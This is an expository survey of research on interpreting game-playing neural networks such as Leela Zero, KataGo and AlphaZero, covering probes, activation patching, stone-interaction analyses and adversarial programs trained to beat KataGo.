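The main objection to probing is that a network can contain information without using it. Another is that a probe for ko might have detected something else that coincides with ko in ordinary games but not on an unusual board.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) addressed the objection by pairing probes with tests of play. It studied an AlphaZero program for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells and the first to connect their own two opposite edges wins. One of the named patterns in Hex is the *bridge*, in which two stones of the same color share two empty neighboring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the owner can connect the stones by filling the other.

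For each of nine such concepts, Lovering and colleagues built 2,500 boards, some containing the pattern and some with the same stones scattered. They fitted probes to these boards and, as a control, to scrambled versions in which they had moved every cell's contents according to a fixed scheme. The scrambled boards hold the same information but make no sense as Hex, so only the probe's advantage over the control counts. For each pattern that helps a player connect, they also built 100 boards on which the program wins if it gives the replies the pattern calls for and loses otherwise.

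By the end of training, the probes and the tests of play broadly agreed: the connecting patterns were readable in the network, and the program could use them to win. Earlier in training, the program's play began to improve before the probe results did, which is the opposite of the mismatch the objection describes. Lovering and colleagues think that the search finds the right replies first, and that the network picks them up later as it learns to match the search. For a while, the program as a whole could use a bridge that was barely readable in its network, so a researcher who relied on probes alone would have underestimated the program.

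The concept of a *dead cell* did worse on both counts. A dead cell cannot affect the result whichever player fills it, so playing there wastes a move. The fully trained program still played in dead cells in a quarter of the tests. This may be because it was trained only to win, and a wasted move loses nothing once the game is decided. Lovering and colleagues warn that some sound concepts that are useful to people may matter little to the program, which is a limitation for anyone hoping to learn from it.

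They did not show that the program uses what the probe reads to find the right reply. That would require linking individual mistakes, for example by showing that when the network fails to register a bridge on a board, it also misplays that board. A more direct method is to change the network's internal activity and see whether its move changes. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* did this for ladders in Leela Zero and found that some readable channels had no effect. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, similarly criticises probing work on mazes, Othello and chess for describing what a network represents without analysing the algorithm it has learned.

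Some newer work on Go does include interventions. In 2026 Yang, Meng and Wen trained a GPT-style model to predict moves in life-and-death problems, local puzzles about whether a group can survive. They gave it no rules or strategic instruction, and it produced correct sequences 94.7 per cent of the time. Their probes found structure corresponding to liberties, eyes and the status of groups. To test whether the model uses this structure, they altered its internal activity and measured the effect on its predictions. However, the model learned only local puzzles and received the board as input, from which anyone can count liberties. The result may not carry over to a program like KataGo, which has to weigh a local fight against the rest of the board.

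### Concepts without a label

A probe needs labels, so it can find only concepts that people have already named or can define, and it can miss a concept if the definition is slightly wrong. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a case in Othello, a game played with black and white discs. Researchers had used linear probes to look for "black", "white" and "empty" squares in a model that predicts Othello moves, and the probes had failed. Neel Nanda and colleagues then tried "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and the probes worked. The model already held the information, but organized it by whose disc was on each square, not by the disc's color. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that representing a square relative to the player is often more natural for the model.

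Superhuman programs make this problem worse. Suppose AlphaGo let its opponents build walls because it had a finer concept of influence than human players did. A probe trained on the human concept would then make errors wherever the two concepts differ. Those errors would lower its score, but so would a network that represented influence poorly. McGrath and colleagues face the same ambiguity with threats in chess. A low score could mean that AlphaZero does not compute the threats, or that it weighs them differently from Stockfish.

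A probe's errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will play the exchange out, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for more of it in advance. A similar study of the boards where a probe for "influence" goes wrong might show where a Go network's representation of influence differs from the human concept.

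Other methods don't need labels. Ju and colleagues drew maps of the attention values in their Transformer network for Go. Each map shows how much weight the network gives to every other point when it processes a given point. One map highlighted white stones that would survive to the end of the game, and another highlighted the stones involved in a ladder. These examples are suggestive, but with 12 sets of attention values and 361 points, a single board produces more than 4,000 maps, and a few are likely to resemble something familiar. Ju and colleagues did not test whether the same map highlights living stones across many games.

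A *sparse autoencoder* searches more systematically. As *Position* (2025) explains, it is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity **x** from another list of numbers, **z**, most of which must be zero for any one input. In one common version, training reduces

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt activity and the second term penalises using many entries of **z** at once. The idea is that a whole collection of games may involve thousands of concepts while a single position involves only a few, so individual entries may come to stand for individual concepts. Nobody has to name them beforehand, although someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

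Researchers have tried this on chess and Othello models, but there is little sign of comparable work on Go networks, even in 2025 and 2026. Their evaluations also depend on human labels again. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* checks the entries against about 1,000 properties that a program can compute, and reports an entry that responds when an *en passant* capture, a special pawn move, is available. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* scores each entry by how well hand-written features of the board predict it. An entry for a new concept would score badly on either measure and look like noise. Chess researchers have gone further, extracting unnamed concepts from AlphaZero and trying to teach them to grandmasters.

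Researchers can also look for concepts without examining the network's internals. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to write short computer rules that hold more often in positions KataGo rates as winning than in those it rates as losing. One rule compares how many stones each player has in groups with at most two liberties. Another estimates territory from nearby stones. Both ideas are familiar, but a person can read and apply these rules, unlike a probe's weights.

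The rules were much less successful at explaining particular moves. Press and Golubev tested them on new boards that followed a good move, boards that followed a weaker one, and near misses in which a later mistake lost the advantage. A rule's score is its accuracy on whichever kind of board it handles worst. The best language model averaged 0.31 in Go, up from 0.16 when asked for explanations directly. With eight boards of each kind, tossing a coin for every board would score about 0.35 on average.

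In chess, Press and Golubev also tried an earlier method, which ranks 21 probes of Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program, and has a language model write a commentary based on the top five. The commentaries scored 0.05, compared with 0.03 for the same language model without the probes and 0.30 with the discovered rules. In one game, the language model wrote that a knight stood in the centre, which was true but did little to distinguish the good positions from the bad.

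## Tracing how a network reads a ladder

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du used interventions instead of probes, altering parts of Leela Zero's internal activity to see how its moves changed. The study focuses on one tactic, the ladder, but also traces how the network stores its evaluation of passing and of who is winning.

### Why ladders

Du picked a narrow tactic because most moves in Go depend on weighing many parts of the board against each other, which would be very hard to trace through a network with 47 million adjustable numbers. A simple ladder depends only on whether a defending stone lies in its path. The idea of studying a narrow task came from work on language models, in which researchers had traced how a network completes a sentence such as "Mary gave an apple to" with the name of the other person mentioned.

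KataGo is stronger than Leela Zero but was unsuitable, because its input includes the results of its ladder routine. A search for ladder knowledge inside the network might find only those results being passed along. Leela Zero's input has 18 grids. Sixteen show each player's stones over the last eight positions, and two show whose turn it is, so the network has to work out anything about ladders from the stones.

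Wu trained a version of KataGo without any of its Go-specific inputs, including the ladder grids and liberty counts, and without two small rules about passing. After about two days, it was rated 1,168, compared with 1,329 for the full version. Because the test removed all of these together, the effect of the ladder grids alone is unknown.

Programs without such help learn ladders late or badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) lists ladders among the known weaknesses of Go programs, and early versions of Leela Zero could not read them at all. AlphaGo Zero learned them long after other basics, and ELF OpenGo never fully did. ELF OpenGo's ladder play generally improved while the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, stayed fixed, and got worse for a while when Tian and colleagues reduced the rate. Smaller adjustments should not make a program lose a general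 rule for ladders, so this fits their suspicion that the network memorised situations. The evidence is not conclusive, because the program's overall strength also varied a lot during training.

One cause is that information spreads slowly across a convolutional network, which is probably why Ju and colleagues' network with Transformer layers recognised ladders better. Another is a shortage of examples. Du notes that players almost never play ladders out in real games, presumably because both sides can see how they will end. The tree search cannot easily make up for these problems either. The Go player xela points out in *How LZ reads out ladders* that reading a ladder can mean looking about 60 moves ahead. A search of 1,600 passes will get that far only if it concentrates on the ladder, which depends largely on the policy network already rating the ladder's moves highly.

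### Fifty pairs of boards

Du switched off the search and generated 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair have the same ladder under way, with Black attacking and about to move, but one also has a *ladder breaker*, a white stone in the ladder's path. Black should continue the ladder only if there is no breaker. The policy network gave the continuing move an average probability of 39.7 per cent without the breaker and 3.4 per cent with it.

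So the network can tell the boards apart, at least for the two starting lengths used in the pairs. Other lengths were left out because the network judged both shorter and longer ladders much less accurately. Du thinks it struggles with the longer ones because they are so rare in the training games. A person who follows the zigzag across the board doesn't have this problem, because the method is the same however many stones are already in the ladder.

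### Activation patching

Du used activation patching to find out which parts of the network are responsible for the difference. The researcher runs the network on the board with the breaker and saves its internal activity. The researcher then runs it on the matching board without the breaker, but overwrites the activity at one chosen place with the saved values and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the probability of the ladder move drops, the overwritten part carries information about the breaker that affects the network's choice.

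Du measured the drop in log probabilities, written here as ℓ:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 100 per cent means the network treats the board as if the breaker were there. The move's log probability averaged −0.925 without the breaker and −3.375 with it. In an invented example, patching one part of the network lowers the log probability to −2.6, so the score is −1.675 divided by −2.45, or 68 per cent. In ordinary terms, the move's probability falls from 39.7 to 7.4 per cent, which is 89 per cent of the way to 3.4. The logarithmic score is lower because it measures ratios, so a fall from 8 per cent to 4 counts as much as a fall from 40 to 20.

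The scores of separate parts need not add up to 100 per cent. A reader of the study pointed out that the helpful parts can total more than 100 if other parts counteract them. Some of Leela Zero's late blocks do this, making the network less confident in a ladder that works. Du suggests that these blocks may keep the network from being overconfident, but did not test this.

Ordinary patching also affects everything downstream of the chosen part. Each block in Leela Zero adds its result to a running total, so information can go through a block or bypass it. Even three blocks allow eight routes from input to output. A refinement called *path patching* changes the activity along one route without changing the others. Du used it to separate a block's direct effect on the move from its effect through later blocks.

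### One early channel and a large remainder

Leela Zero has 40 blocks with 256 channels each. When Du patched the channels one at a time, 104 of them had an effect of less than 1 per cent, so a good part of the network contributes little to reading ladders. The first ten blocks had almost no direct effect on the move, but later blocks relied heavily on what the first five had computed.

Most of that early contribution goes through a single channel, number 118. Patching it in the first five blocks gave a score of 79.9 per cent, which would lower the ladder move from 39.7 per cent to about 5.6. The next most important channel scored 15.7 per cent, which would lower the move only to about 27. The patch to channel 118 replaces 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the blocks produce for one board. This is much stronger evidence than a high probe score, because changing those few numbers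 is enough to make the network much less likely to play a ladder that works.

How the network uses the channel afterwards is much less clear. The later processing is spread widely through the network, and a full map of it would have to pick out the important parts from 10,240 combinations of block and channel. The largest such map at the time was of a language model with only 156 components to choose from. Du decided against making one for Leela Zero because it would have taken too much computation and been too large to be informative.

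The study also only partly explains how channel 118 forms. Du found 154 combinations of block and channel that help to produce it. Together they accounted for 31.5 per cent of the ladder judgement, about two fifths of channel 118's own share. Du therefore located a bottleneck in the computation, but not the steps that lead into or out of it.

Du calls channel 118 a "breaker indicator" and warns that it does not detect ladders, since it barely changes when moving a stone removes the ladder. It might only register a defending stone somewhere along a diagonal, while other parts of the network determine whether that stone matters. The study does not test this idea or explain how the network recognises the start of a ladder.

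Du concludes that the network works out the ladder's outcome almost as soon as information from the breaker can reach the ladder. The patching result alone supports a weaker conclusion, because the patch replaces the channel's activity over the whole board, including the area around the breaker. It shows that the channel carries the decisive difference, but not that the outcome is already represented at the point where Black would play.

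Channel 118 also works only for ladders running from the upper right to the lower left. A convolutional network is not designed to treat a rotated Go board as equivalent to the original, so Leela Zero had to learn each of the four directions separately. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on this part of the study, found what seems to be a similar early channel for each of the other three. The network handles all four directions about equally well, but a beginner who understands a ladder in one direction does not have to learn the others separately.

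### Reading the layers in between

Patching shows which parts matter, but not which move the network ranks highest partway through its computation. To find that out, Du skipped the remaining blocks and fed the running total after each block directly into the *policy head*, the last few layers, which turn activity into move probabilities. This technique, called the *logit lens*, works only if the early blocks store information in roughly the form that the policy head was trained to use.

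In Leela Zero, the shape of the position is recognisable after the first block. In two examples, the moves the network finally rated highest already stood out about a quarter of the way through. But across 50 boards from real games, the full set of probabilities did not come close to the final one until after block 30. Du also found that a channel mostly keeps the same role from block to block, so it makes sense to follow channel 118 through five of them.

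A network could judge a ladder by playing it out internally, and Du looked for signs of this. Some channels appeared to play ladders out, but they had no effect on the move. For this reason, and because the judgement forms so early, Du concluded that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics, without an internal search.

That conclusion may not hold for other positions or programs. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues used activation patching on Leela Chess Zero and found that it represents future moves. They gave it puzzles with one winning line and patched one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move of the solution would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. The network was a Transformer, not a convolutional network, and the solutions were far shorter than a ladder.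 Leela Zero may look ahead in short fights even if it doesn't in ladders.

The chess network is also a reason for caution in reading intermediate layers. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the logit lens to it and found puzzles that the middle layers solved but the final output got wrong. Using the same selection criteria, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was still working in the forgotten positions, and in 97 per cent of them the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

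Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favoured safe play, since most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. When they adjusted the network's activity to counteract that preference, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. So a network can use the relevant information, work out the right answer and still play something else. A researcher who finds a sound method for reading ladders in the middle of a Go network would still have to check what the later layers do with the result.

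### Passing and the checkerboard

Du also studied how Leela Zero stores information that applies to the whole board. The network normally stores information about a point at the matching place in its grids, but passing has no point on the board. Du examined the numbers in the policy head and found that the network stores its estimate for passing along the top edge, shifting some other information down one row to make room. Stones are relatively uncommon on the edge, so this space is often free, although the corners are free even more often.

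According to the same numbers, activity on the third row from the bottom should slightly raise the probability of passing. Du tested this by inventing a position with the likely moves along that row, then rotating it to make three equivalent positions. The network rated the moves almost identically in all four, but it was two to three times as likely to pass in the original as in the others.

This is the study's most convincing demonstration, because Du predicted an odd behaviour by examining the network's internals and then produced it just by arranging stones. Few people would otherwise have thought to try that board. The behaviour is a flaw, since the right time to pass does not depend on the board's orientation.

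The *value head*, the part of the network that estimates who is winning, first reduces all 256 channels to one 19-by-19 grid. It then takes evidence for the player to move from points in one checkerboard-like pattern, and evidence against from points in a second, offset by one column. Certain operations in image networks are known to produce checkerboard patterns, but Leela Zero uses none of those operations, and Du could not explain where its patterns come from.

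No Go player thinks of a lead as a checkerboard, so this part of the network seems to have no human counterpart, but other parts may. In the discussion under the study, one expert player described a smaller network trained only to predict human moves, with no information about who won. It still developed a feature that a Go player would recognise as a rough map of each side's territory. The checkerboard may therefore be only the format in which the last step stores an estimate that earlier layers build from more familiar ideas. Du did not trace the estimate back to those layers.

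### What a player could learn from it

Readers of the study will learn a good deal about Leela Zero but nothing new about ladders. Knowing that channel 118 responds to a breaker doesn't help anyone spot one on a real board. The only rule a player could use is the one Du explains at the start so that readers can follow the experiment, and it came from Go players. Even a complete account of the network's method might not help a player much, because the method works less well than the beginner's rule when a ladder is unusually short or long.

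The experiment also used only artificial ladders, and in each pair the breaker was a single stone. In real games, a stone beside the path can matter, or the defender may be able to threaten something along the way. Du's result does not show how much channel 118 contributes in such positions, or how often the search would correct the network's mistakes.

Starting with ladders was still sensible, because researchers can check their method against a known answer. Tracing a less well-defined idea might teach players more. The same expert player doubted that a strong network simply counts liberties, and thought it more likely to track something like "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. If a group has two liberties but the opponent needs a preparatory move before filling one of them, the group has three fighting liberties. Experts rely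 on this idea without an exact definition, so tracing the mechanism in a network might help them define it more precisely.

The main obstacle to tracing an idea that people don't yet have is constructing the pairs of boards. Du could build them only because people already knew that the breaker was the stone that mattered. Jenner and colleagues partly avoided this problem in chess by looking for small changes to a position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly changed a strong network's output but barely changed a weaker one's. A researcher could do the same in Go by searching for single stones that change a strong network's evaluation of an early 3-3 invasion but not a weaker network's. Patching could then show which parts of the strong network respond to the difference, but a person would still have to work out what those stones have in common.

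## Breaking an evaluation into patterns of stones

A researcher tracing a ladder through Leela Zero had to know beforehand which stone mattered. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, tried to avoid this by removing chosen stones from a board in every possible combination and recording how KataGo's evaluation changed. They used the changes to calculate what each set of stones adds to the evaluation beyond what its members add separately. They hoped to find shapes that players did not know and to teach them, and no other study has tried so directly to get teachable shapes out of a Go program.

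### What two stones add together

The method uses only KataGo's value network, without the search. Zhou and colleagues convert its estimate of White's chance of winning, *p*, into an *advantage score*:

$$v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is the logarithm of White's odds. An even position scores 0, a 73 per cent chance of winning scores 1, and a 27 per cent chance scores −1.

Suppose White's score is 0 with neither of two stones on the board, 0.2 with only the first and 0.3 with only the second. If their effects simply added up, the score with both would be 0.5. But the network gives 1.0, so the pair has an *interaction* of 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.5. Two white stones that close off a corner together might have a positive interaction, while two that do the same job would have a negative one.

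The interaction of a larger set is the part of its score that the interactions of its smaller subsets leave unexplained:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

Here *S* is the set of chosen stones, *T* runs through all its subsets, including the empty one and *S* itself, and |*S*| and |*T*| are the numbers of stones in *S* and *T*. The board *x*<sub>T</sub> keeps the stones in *T* and leaves out the other stones in *S*. For three stones, the formula gives the score with all three, minus the scores of the three pairs, plus the scores of the three single stones, minus the score with none.

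The economist John Harsanyi proposed this quantity in 1963 for a model of bargaining, so researchers call it the Harsanyi interaction or Harsanyi dividend. Adding up the interactions of every subset of a group gives the group's score exactly. Zhou and colleagues rely on this property to show that their explanation is faithful to the network, but the property holds for any list of scores, including random numbers. We learn something about KataGo from this method only if a few interactions nearly reproduce the scores.

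### From 1,024 boards to a few hundred patterns

Zhou and colleagues took a position from a game KataGo played against itself and picked five white and five black stones. They had the network evaluate the board with each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of those ten stones, leaving all the others in place. Twenty stones would require more than a million boards, and a hundred about 10³⁰. *Learning to Understand* (2024), which studies the same decomposition under the name Möbius transform, gives a faster method for cases where few interactions matter. But it warns that large models may need methods that cope better with many small interactions and with interactions that tend to occur together.

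An ordinary interaction is an AND relationship, since it takes effect only when every stone in the set is present. Some relationships in Go are closer to OR. Either of two stones may be enough to break a ladder, for example, and the second then adds nothing. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide each board's score into an AND part and an OR part. An optimisation procedure chooses the division that makes this total as small as possible:

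$$\sum_{S} |I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)|$$

This *sparsity penalty* favours descriptions in which most interactions are zero, but it does not always determine a single description. In the two-stone example, one description gives 0.2 to the first stone, 0.3 to the second and 0.5 to the AND of both. Another gives nothing to the first stone, 0.1 to the second, 0.2 to the OR and 0.7 to the AND. Both reproduce all four scores and have a penalty of 1.0, but only the former gives the first stone any value of its own. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often such ties arise with ten stones.

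The procedure can also adjust each board's score by up to 0.38 to absorb random error, which is enough to turn an even position into a 59 per cent chance of winning. Zhou and colleagues allow this because errors accumulate when scores are combined. An interaction among *m* stones combines 2<sup>m</sup> scores, and if their errors are independent, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of scores. It is almost three times as large for three stones as for a single score, and 32 times as large for ten. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which applies the same extraction method to language models, also warns about noise, especially for large sets.

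At first, most of the strong interactions involved many stones, so they were hard to learn and unlikely to recur in other games. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to lopsided boards, where one side has several more stones than the other and another stone hardly changes the score. Suppose the score is 3 with one extra white stone and 4 with two or three, wherever they stand. The formula then gives each stone 3, each pair −2 and the trio 1, even though the stones' arrangement has no effect on the score.

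Zhou and colleagues remove such artefacts by subtracting a correction that depends only on the difference between the numbers of white and black stones. The correction starts as the average score of boards with that difference, and the optimisation then adjusts it. They also describe an optional extra penalty on sets of six or more stones. This would make the patterns easier to teach, but they would then be simple partly because the researchers wanted to find simple ones.

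Before the correction, 80 to 85 per cent of the interactions were negligible. After it, more than 90 per cent were small across 50 positions. About 100 to 250 interactions in each position were at least 15 per cent as strong as the strongest. Zhou and colleagues then checked that the interactions reproduced the network's scores on all the reduced boards. But their formula adds up every interaction, including the small ones, so a close match is nearly guaranteed.

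*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) reports a stricter check on networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes. The 100 strongest interactions for each input accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs. The number of strong interactions averaged between 10 and 79, depending on the network. KataGo's evaluations therefore seem harder to compress, although the two studies may not have used the same cut-off.

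Zhang and colleagues also prove that interactions are sparse under certain conditions. One condition is that the network's average output rises as the researcher hides less of the input. This is plausible for a network that recognises photographs, since its confidence usually rises as more of the picture is revealed. In Go, returning a black stone to the board normally lowers White's score, so there is no reason to expect a steady rise. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether KataGo meets the conditions for such a proof, and rely on the sparsity they measured.

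### What professionals made of the shapes

A player could not learn 250 patterns for every position, so Zhou and colleagues looked for *coalitions*, groups of stones that many interactions share. If the strong interactions include {1, 3, 8}, {1, 3, 8, 9} and {1, 3, 4, 5, 8}, then stones 1, 3 and 8 form a coalition. Its contribution to White's score is

$$\varphi(T) = \sum_{S \supseteq T} \frac{|T|}{|S|}\left[I_{\text{and}}(S) + I_{\text{or}}(S)\right].$$

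The group receives a share of every interaction that contains all its stones, in proportion to the number of stones in the group. If the three interactions above were 0.4, −0.8 and 0.5, the group's contribution would be 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.1. A contribution near zero can therefore result from strong effects that cancel out.

Zhou and colleagues marked 50 groups by hand with guidance from professional players, then asked the players for their opinion of the results. Many results made sense to them. In one position, adding a certain white stone to a group lowered the group's contribution, and the players agreed that the stone did little for White. In another, replacing one white stone with a different one lowered the group's contribution. The players explained that the first stone protected four others, while the second had much less value.

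Other results baffled them. One group of three stones had a contribution of 1.00, which favours White, while another group that shared two of those stones had −1.15. In a different position, two groups of four stones that differed by a single stone had contributions of 1.34 and −1.71. Taken at face value, the first multiplies White's odds of winning by almost four, and the second divides them by more than five. Any interaction that contains all five stones in the two groups counts equally towards both, so the gap must come from interactions that include one of the two differing stones but not the other. The totals do not show which interactions those are, so a player can learn little from them.

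The formula may cause part of the difficulty. In the two-stone example, the pair raises White's score by 1.0, but its contribution is only 0.5, because the formula leaves out what each stone does alone. The second stone's own contribution is 0.3 plus half of 0.5, or 0.55. That is more than the pair's 0.5, so by Zhou and colleagues' reasoning the first stone is a poor move, even though adding it to the second raises White's score from 0.3 to 1.0.

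So a lower contribution for a larger group is not good evidence that the extra stone is weak, and some of the agreement with the professionals may be coincidence. Some of the puzzles may also be artefacts. If two white stones both help White but serve the same purpose, their interaction is negative, so the pair can appear to favour Black. Comparing the network's scores with and without a stone would be a simpler test of its value.

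In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023) developed the formula for contributions. They proved that a group's contribution differs from the sum of its members' contributions because of interactions that include some members but not all. They also devised a measure, from 0 to 1, of how far a network treats a group as a unit. On artificial problems with known patterns, it averaged 0.95 for genuine groups and 0.01 for false ones. The measure could help decide which of the baffling Go shapes deserve attention, but Zheng and colleagues report only contributions and players' reactions from their own Go experiment.

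For that experiment they hired five expert players to compare KataGo's patterns with human intuition. They followed the players' advice to leave out groups of more than six stones, which often had little effect and were probably noise. Some of the remaining shapes went against the players' intuition. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people judge a shape by reading a few moves ahead, while the network has learned long-term regularities from many more games. That is possible, but the same explanation could be given just as easily for a meaningless shape.

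### Boards that never occur in play

All these numbers depend on KataGo's evaluations of boards with missing stones, and many such boards would never arise in a game. In 352 of the 1,024 combinations, the numbers of white and black stones left from the chosen ten differ by two or more. Even a balanced board can be unrealistic, since removing one stone from a black wall around a white group may give White a way out that Black would never have left open. The interaction then partly measures how badly Black needed that stone, because the stones around it were placed as if it were there.

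The correction for lopsided boards accounts only for the number of stones, so KataGo may still misjudge unnatural arrangements, as value networks can with unusual positions. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports badly inaccurate evaluations in a problem built on a rare capturing pattern, perhaps because the training games contained too few examples. If KataGo misjudges some of the reduced boards, its errors become part of the interactions, and a player who studies them may learn those errors.

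Adding stones is closer to real play. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) place one extra stone at random and measure how KataGo's ownership predictions change across the board. The changes show how strongly different groups depend on each other.

Outside researchers do not appear to have published a critique of the Go results, but the group has raised a more general doubt. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, acknowledge that no theory guarantees that a set of inputs with a strong interaction represents a meaningful concept that carries over to other inputs, so they treat this as a question for experiments.

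### Whether anyone learned from the patterns

Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people played better after being taught the shapes. The professionals who interpreted the shapes also co-wrote the study, so their reactions do not show what an independent player would gain. Zheng and colleagues report that their expert players "say they have learned some new knowledge", but do not describe that knowledge or report any test of it.

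Quanshi Zhang, the senior author of both studies, had pursued the same goal earlier in *Explaining AlphaGo* (Ling, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which analysed ELF OpenGo's value network to find which existing stones worked together with a new one. Players ranked four dan marked the links they saw, and these had a similarity of 0.36 to the extracted links, where 1 would be complete agreement. The players still rated the extracted links 3.7 out of 5 on average. The low similarity might mean that the network linked stones differently from the players or that the method was inaccurate, and the ratings are not enough to tell which.

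An explanation that looks reasonable can also make people play worse. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, compared three methods that highlight the pieces behind a program's move, based on what happens when something on the board is changed or removed. They gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, sometimes with highlighting and sometimes without:

| Help given | Puzzles solved | Average time |
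|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| Puri and colleagues' method | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| First earlier method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Second earlier method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Puri and colleagues describe the second earlier method as marginally better than no help, but their own figures show that players did far worse with it than without help. The players saw the highlighting while they solved the puzzles, so the experiment measured immediate help, not learning. For Go, Puri and colleagues offer only an example position. Nobody seems to have tested the Go shapes on players the way researchers tested AlphaZero's chess concepts on grandmasters.

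It is also unclear whether these shapes apply across many boards, as concepts would. Each contribution belongs to particular stones on a particular board, with all the other stones held fixed. Zhou and colleagues illustrate three small patterns that carry over from one position to another and an eight-stone pattern that does not. Zhang and colleagues measured this more thoroughly in a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, where the 100 most common patterns covered 83 per cent of the strong interactions in an average photograph. A similar list for Go would be harder to make, because boards have no standard parts like a left eye or a nose, and someone would have to decide when two groups of stones on different boards count as the same shape.

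Even a recurring shape is of limited use to a student who doesn't know why it is good or bad. Go teachers warn beginners about the *empty triangle*, three stones of one colour that fill three corners of a small square and leave the fourth empty, and explain that it has seven liberties while three stones in a row have eight. From this, a student can see that the empty triangle may be fine when it captures something or when liberties do not matter. But a student told only that four stones contribute 1.34 cannot tell whether those stones would still help White after the next move.

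## Positions that superhuman programs misjudge

KataGo's evaluations, on which Zhou and colleagues based their patterns, are badly wrong on some boards. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found such boards by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. A novice could beat this program, but it won most of its games against KataGo by exploiting an error about liberties that few human players would make.

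### An opponent trained to beat one program

The attacking program started as a small network with random settings. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves, so training rewarded whatever beat KataGo, whether or not it was good Go. In its tree search, it used KataGo's own policy network to predict KataGo's replies. It faced early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest one with more and more search.

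The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It did this by leaving a few stones inside KataGo's area. Human players would have agreed that these stones were dead and removed them, but under the computer rules used in these games, KataGo got no points for the territory around them. KataGo passed as if it had won, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

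Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against KataGo with that rule, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It also won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the ordinary version, without the rule, at 4,096 visits per move. A visit is one pass of the search, and the researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits per move. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games to the attacker, which used only 600 visits.

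This attacker is a poor player. One of its creators, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the first attacker by more than 250, according to the project's records in *Human games*. The second attacker also played over 2,300 games against the public on the online server KGS, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its wins over KataGo therefore come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

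### The misjudged ring

In a typical win, the attacker places four stones in a square in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounds them, and by normal standards they are dead. KataGo's surrounding stones eventually form a closed ring, which the attacker surrounds from outside over the next hundred moves or so. The ring follows the same rules as any other group, and it can have liberties both inside and outside. KataGo could save it by capturing the stones inside or some of those outside. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, it had until move 189 to do so, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of such a game, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

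To check that the ring was responsible, they made pairs of boards that differed by one or two stones. The change opened the ring but did not affect the liberty counts, the best moves or the life or death of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report results for a similar pair on an 11-by-11 board, using a program they had trained. Black was winning on both boards. The program gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning on average with the ring closed, and 1.7 per cent with one stone changed.

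The programs fail the test of changed boards here because their evaluations swing after a change that should make no difference, whereas Leela Zero's channel 118 failed it because it did not respond to a change that mattered.

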